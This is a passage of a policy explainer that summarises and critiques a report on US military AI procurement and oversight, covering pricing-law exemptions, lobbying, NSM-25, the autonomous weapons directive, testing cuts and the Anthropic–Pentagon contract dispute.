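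Congress has weakened the law over time. It raised the threshold from $100,000 in 1962 to $10 million in 2025, which is roughly nine times as high after adjusting for inflation. A high threshold also makes it easier to avoid the law by splitting up a purchase. The spare parts supplier TransDigm avoided providing certified data on 95 percent of its contracts between 2017 and 2019, and made $20.8 million in excess profits. Congress has also exempted "nontraditional" contractors, meaning companies that don't typically do business with the military.

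Commercial items are exempt too, because a company with many private customers is assumed to face price competition already. In the 1990s, Congress extended this exemption to products merely "of a type" that the public uses. The Pentagon has applied it to Maven Smart System licenses and to Anduril's underwater drones. Toh and Ayoub argue that commercial prices are a poor guide because few private customers need software that handles classified information or a drone that carries weapons.

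The third way is the "other transaction" agreement, which avoids the rules on certified prices and competition. Defense Secretary Hegseth prefers it for buying software. Congress first allowed the Pentagon to use these agreements in 1989, as a pilot program to attract partners such as universities. The defense act for 2016 let the Pentagon move a successful prototype into production without another competition. Spending on the agreements rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. The headset contract was one of them, as were the 2025 awards to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, worth up to $800 million in total.

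Most of the money has gone to large traditional contractors, according to the sources Toh and Ayoub cite. The main source is from 2019. The definition of a nontraditional contractor is loose enough that Microsoft, Google and Palantir have all qualified.

The evidence that these exemptions cost taxpayers money comes mostly from older equipment. Honeywell doubled the price of a helicopter engine after it became a commercial item, and Lockheed inflated the price of aircraft parts. The closest software example, in an endnote, is from 2015, when VMware and its reseller Carahsoft paid $75.5 million to settle claims that they had concealed their commercial prices and overcharged the government. None of the examples shows Palantir, Anduril or an AI lab overcharging. That may be because nobody has the data to check, but it means this part of the argument is a warning based on other industries. Cost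 data may also be less useful for software, which is expensive to develop and cheap to copy, so a fair price depends heavily on how many customers share the development cost.

### The case for buying faster

Hegseth accepts that looser rules carry risks. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In other words, he would rather waste some money on bad purchases than send troops to fight with outdated equipment.

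Palantir's Shyam Sankar traces the problem to a 1993 dinner at which the Pentagon warned contractors to expect deep cuts. The companies then merged until five dominated the industry, which he thinks hurt innovation. He wants more competition and fewer rules. Lauren Dailey, a former Pentagon procurement specialist, argued that the Pentagon can set its terms for aircraft carriers because it is the only buyer, but that to a Silicon Valley company it is "not even an important minority buyer". A company with plenty of other customers can refuse to do the paperwork. A startup, though, may run out of money between a successful prototype and a production contract.

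Toh and Ayoub agree with Sankar that consolidation has hurt the military, but they disagree that removing the pricing rules will fix the problem. They point out that the 1962 law applies only where competition is lacking, so the Pentagon can't sensibly replace it with the "competitive pressures of the market". They add that contractors have to report costs a business already tracks, and can claim back what they spend on complying.

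This answer is convincing for an established supplier like Palantir, whose software the military would find costly to replace, but less so for a startup, which has to worry about the burden before it has won a contract. The 1994 law that broadened the commercial exemption has also helped newcomers, because it requires the Pentagon to look for commercial products before developing its own. Palantir had to sue under that law in 2016 to win an Army contract.

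Toh and Ayoub want Congress to lower the threshold for certified data to $750,000, narrow the definition of a commercial item and promote competitive bidding. The proposed threshold is stricter than the original $100,000 after inflation, which would be a little over $1 million today. On its own, it would miss many AI companies, which would remain exempt as nontraditional contractors. Narrowing that category would probably have more effect, and could still exempt real startups.

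Frank Kendall, who ran Pentagon purchasing under President Obama, encouraged the use of other transaction agreements in some cases, but told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that they carry "a potential for abuse" and a risk of corruption. It is hard to say whether the agreements deliver better technology. The inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that the Pentagon didn't know how many it had or what they were worth, and congressional auditors again found the data inadequate in September 2025.

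The public often knows less about the military's AI contracts. The Intercept had to sue for the records behind *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), which covers the military's work with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In spring 2026, Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, SpaceX and others signed agreements to provide AI on classified networks, and the Pentagon has released few details.

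Wilkins's article on the report, *The Military’s AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say*, was blunter than the report itself and described an "AI hype problem" that could end in catastrophe. Toh and Ayoub warn of serious harm to civilians, but they also think AI may be useful for forecasting repairs and organizing supplies, and they call for a balance between speed and caution.

### Lobbying and appointments

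Palantir spent $4.4 million on lobbying in 2025, about double its 2020 total, and Anduril spent $1.7 million, about triple. Lockheed spent $11.7 million, but Palantir spent about 30 times as much relative to its defense revenue. Palantir and Lockheed also lobby on other business. All three companies had spent more in 2024, according to an endnote, which makes the evidence of rising influence less clear.

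Toh and Ayoub also list eight senior officials in the second Trump administration who came from defense technology companies or investment firms. Michael Obadal, a former senior director at Anduril, became undersecretary of the Army, responsible for its purchasing strategy. He has said he will give up his remaining Anduril stock and stay out of most matters affecting the company's finances. The Army also made Sankar and three other technology executives lieutenant colonels in the Reserve, to advise on AI. The Army says they will have no part in its contracts with private companies, but Toh and Ayoub argue that their advice could still lead it to buy more of what their companies sell. Toh and Ayoub's evidence shows that the industry has unusual access to the people who write the purchasing rules, but they don't identify a contract that any of these people steered to a former or current employer.

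## What gaps do they see in the rules on military AI?

Other rules govern how the military tests and uses an AI system after buying it. Toh and Ayoub think these rules leave too much to the agencies and their suppliers. They examined the Defense Department's 2020 Responsible AI Principles, a 2024 presidential memorandum called NSM-25, and Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons. Three months after their report was published, President Trump rescinded NSM-25 and ordered the directive updated.

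### The Responsible AI Principles

The department adopted the principles to promote ethical and lawful uses of AI. They aren't legally binding, though the department can write them into directives or contracts. In 2021 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that works with Silicon Valley, turned them into guidelines with worksheets. Vendors had to explain, for example, how they would stop someone from manipulating a model.

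Toh and Ayoub report that when the unit reviewed the results in 2022, it found that contractors tended to leave out sensitive information and even basic details of how their algorithms worked. The department lacked "appropriate personnel or tools" to check the answers and was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor". This is strong evidence because the Pentagon was criticizing its own program. The unit took the guidelines off its website in 2025, and it is unclear whether anyone still follows them.

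### NSM-25

President Biden's memorandum covered AI in national security systems, except for autonomous and semiautonomous weapons. It prohibited a few uses and classed others as "high-impact", such as labeling someone a terrorist or tracking people for military action based only on their biometric markers. For high-impact uses, agencies had to assess the likely effects, test the system, reduce bias and train the operators.

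Toh and Ayoub object mainly to the exceptions. Agencies could not use AI to infer a person's emotional state unless they had a "lawful and justified reason", which they might well find in combat. An agency's chief AI officer could also waive the safeguards for high-impact uses if following them would gravely damage national security, create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", or increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety. A waiver lasted a year, but the officer could renew it indefinitely.

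They find the ground about privacy and safety puzzling, since the safeguards exist to reduce those risks. But a safeguard can sometimes increase them. Testing for racial bias may mean collecting data on people's race, and delaying software that warns of incoming missiles could lead to deaths. The "unacceptable impediment" ground is the bigger loophole, because most safeguards slow an agency down and the officer who decides works for that agency.

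Outsiders had little chance to object to how agencies used AI. Agencies had to list their high-impact uses but did not have to show the list to Congress or the public. NSM-25 also gave people harmed by AI no way to seek redress, and it left agencies to decide how limits on foreign intelligence surveillance apply to training and using models.

### Directive 3000.09

The Defense Department issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in 2023. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". One example is a drone that finds military installations and fires on them without an operator's approval. A semiautonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

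The directive allows autonomous weapons, but before development, senior officials must review whether the design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Before fielding, they must verify that troops can use the weapon lawfully. According to the Congressional Research Service, the human judgment standard requires broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not approval of each shot. A commander could perhaps meet it by choosing where to send a drone without seeing what it attacks. Toh and Ayoub want a minimum level of human oversight between identifying a target and firing.

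Officials can waive the review for "urgent military need", which the directive doesn't define. In 2019 the department disclosed that no weapon had ever had to go through the review. In 2023 a spokesperson would not discuss the process "with regard to any particular weapon system", according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Perhaps no weapon had met the definition by 2019, or perhaps officials read it narrowly. In 2025 Congress began requiring the department to report waivers to the defense committees, which should make it easier to find out.

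Garamone (2023) wrote in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, the department's own account, that the 2023 revision left the core of the directive unchanged. Toh and Ayoub point to two changes in wording that may matter. In one, testing that once had to "ensure" that a weapon was robust enough to minimize failures now has to "provide sufficient confidence" that it is. The new wording may be more accurate, since no test can guarantee performance in war, but the directive doesn't specify how much confidence is enough.

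The other change is to the definition of "unintended engagements", which testing is supposed to help prevent. The old definition covered force that damages people or objects the operator didn't mean to target, while the new one covers force used *against* them. If a drone hits the right truck and kills a passerby, the old definition, read literally, includes that death, but the new one may not, because the drone didn't fire at the passerby. The department said it was only clarifying the term. Human rights experts fear that the military could now overlook such deaths.

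### Cuts to weapons testing

Testing rules depend on someone checking the tests. Hegseth halved the staff of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees testing of 268 major weapons systems, and ended its contractor support. The Pentagon then asked Congress to cut the office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

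Toh and Ayoub give examples of problems that testing can catch. In an exercise off California, the Navy struggled to coordinate one company's drone boats, which ran Anduril's software, and halted operations for safety. Anduril said it later fixed the problem and acknowledged the value of finding faults "in controlled settings rather than in the field". AI drones that American startups sent to Ukraine fell short of their advertised range and were vulnerable to jamming.

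### One strike, step by step

Suppose the Maven Smart System combines drone footage with phone locations and proposes a house as a target. An officer approves it, and a drone destroys the house. The table is based on Toh and Ayoub's reading of the rules as of March 2026.

| Step | Main rule | What they find missing |
|---|---|---|
| An intelligence agency buys phone locations | The intelligence agencies' own policy | A ban on buying protected data |
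| Software proposes the house | NSM-25, apparently | Tight limits on waivers, and outside checks |
| An officer approves the target | The laws of war | A minimum standard for checking the software's work |
| The drone strikes | Directive 3000.09 | Senior review, since the drone is semiautonomous |
| The military investigates civilian deaths | Its procedures on civilian harm | Guidance on AI's role and on who is responsible |

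If the drone had chosen the house on its own, the directive would have required senior review before development and again before fielding. The officer's approval removes that requirement, even if the officer looked at the screen for ten seconds and the software did nearly all the choosing.

Toh and Ayoub suggest that Congress consider extending senior review to some semiautonomous weapons. Extending it to all of them would also cover ordinary homing missiles. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, recommends the more direct solution of treating the software that selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

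### The dangers

Project Maven began in 2017 as a way to pick out people and objects in aerial footage. The military has since used its technology to identify targets for strikes in Iraq, Syria, Yemen and Ukraine. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven recognized a tank about 60 percent of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30 percent in snow, compared with 84 percent for soldiers. An Air Force system tested in 2021 detected only 25 percent of missile threats because the footage was shot from a different angle than its training footage.

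These results are old, and Toh and Ayoub accept that accuracy may improve. But the Air Force result is still a useful warning that a system can do very well on familiar footage and fail when the battlefield looks different, so a high average score isn't enough.

People tend to defer to a computer's output, especially under pressure, so they may miss the errors that human review is usually expected to catch. This habit is called automation bias. According to press reports, the Israeli military used a tool called Lavender in Gaza to score how likely people were to belong to an armed group. Some analysts reportedly backed up its recommendations with one piece of human intelligence instead of the customary two, and others accepted them with none. Israel's military says its analysts verify such intelligence against other sources. American officers might behave differently, but the reports show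 that a requirement to check can fail in practice.

Toh and Ayoub also worry that AI will make killing feel abstract. Their evidence, such as drone operators calling imminent strikes "play time", is about earlier technology, so how much AI would add to this effect is a guess.

They write most about the danger of secrecy. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls AI inside secret national security programs a "double black box", and Toh and Ayoub add a third box, the companies' trade secrets. In September 2025 an Army memo described "critical deficiencies" in a battlefield communications system from Palantir, Anduril, Microsoft and others, because the Army could not control what users saw or did. The Army says it fixed them immediately. The Pentagon has relied on Scale AI, which supplies it with language models, to develop a framework for testing such models. Industry leaders want "more mature vendors"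 to certify their own software, which Toh and Ayoub compare to Boeing's self-regulation before its two fatal crashes.

### What they recommend

Besides the pricing reforms, Toh and Ayoub make these recommendations:

- The White House should allow waivers of NSM-25's safeguards only for specific and serious security concerns, for at most a year and with a plan to comply. It should require evidence for impact assessments and publish unclassified summaries of high-impact systems, with purchase records and an account of the safeguards.
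- The Defense Department should expand its testing office, keep it independent and go on publishing its annual reports. It should also negotiate for the data it needs to audit commercial systems.
- Congress should write a stronger version of NSM-25 into law, building on Senator Peter Welch's AWARE Act, which would require annual risk reports. It should ask its auditors to review the Pentagon's privacy and civil rights protections, and set up a commission on the risks of mixing commercial and military uses of foundation models.
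- Congress should investigate autonomous and semiautonomous weapons, define "appropriate levels of human judgment" and ban the types that can't meet the standard. It should limit urgent-need exceptions to real emergencies and set an end date for each.
- Congress should adapt surveillance law to AI, pass a consumer privacy law and stop agencies from buying protected data.
- Congress should hire its own technical experts and tighten the rules on campaign finance, lobbying and conflicts of interest.

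Most of these proposals rely on the government to supervise itself better or on Congress to watch more closely. Faiza Patel and Patrick Toomey, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, had gone further in 2024, proposing a permanent independent body to oversee all national security AI in Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*. Congress could create a new body or expand the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programs.

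The body would review a system starting with the decision to deploy it, with access to training data, test results and models. Its members would work full time, and it would have to seek declassification of its reports. It would address the gap in NSM-25 better than annual reports would, but it could only recommend that an agency stop using a system. The existing board on which it is modeled has often lacked a quorum, and in 2023 only one of that board's 25 staff members was identified as a technologist.

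### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Military AI had few binding rules, and one limit on it came from a supplier's contract, in which Anthropic barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the appeals court's opinion. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic refused, and on March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. The Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days and turned to other suppliers.

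The courts have split. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled against the government in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, finding that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic". On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the exclusion in the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. Lin's ruling remained in effect, and Anthropic was considering a further appeal, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

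The Pentagon holds that the law should set the limits and that a supplier shouldn't add its own. Commanders need to know that software will work during a mission, and Anthropic is not an elected body. But "any lawful use" may include much of what Anthropic refused. Courts haven't squarely decided whether agencies need a warrant for data they buy, and Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons. Toh and Ayoub argue that large-scale analysis of Americans' data conflicts with the Fourth Amendment and that automated targeting without enough oversight may violate the laws of war. If courts disagree, current law offers little protection.

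In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen, formerly of the National Security Agency, argues that Congress should set the limits. His co-author Michael Horowitz, who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon under Biden, has more confidence in the existing approach of holding commanders responsible. Horowitz also asks how the country benefits from losing access to a leading AI company.

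### What has changed since March 2026

Trump rescinded NSM-25 on June 5 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* (NSPM-11, 2026). The memorandum requires agencies to adopt AI faster and to prevent companies from disabling or materially altering systems the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. NSPM-11 also bars "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" but does little to clarify which surveillance is unlawful.

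The Electronic Privacy Information Center thinks the memorandum gives agencies little idea of how to protect rights (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*). Horowitz sees more continuity than change, and Klare (2026) counts it as part of a turn toward caution in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The memorandum requires testing and holds commanders accountable, but it immediately dropped NSM-25's prohibitions and high-impact safeguards while giving officials 90 days to write a new policy. That policy should follow the civilian rules on AI where appropriate, which is close to something Toh and Ayoub had asked for.

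The update of Directive 3000.09 was also due within 90 days, by September 3, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published it. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, had warned Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite and asked how the department would protect troops and allies if it shortened testing or reduced human judgment (Gallego, 2026).

Congress has moved toward some of Toh and Ayoub's recommendations. The 2026 defense act requires a standard way to assess the AI models the Pentagon uses, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the 2027 act that would write the directive's review process into law and spell out what human judgment requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The military would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target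 selection, and track failures and near misses. The draft would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

In the example of the house, those records would help investigators work out whether the software or the officer had made the mistake. But as the Arms Control Association describes it, the supervision requirement doesn't require a person to approve each target. The draft also urges the military to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills. The draft would give more work to the testing office that the Pentagon wants to shrink. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the House had passed its own version of the defense bill, while the Senate text was still the committee's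 version.
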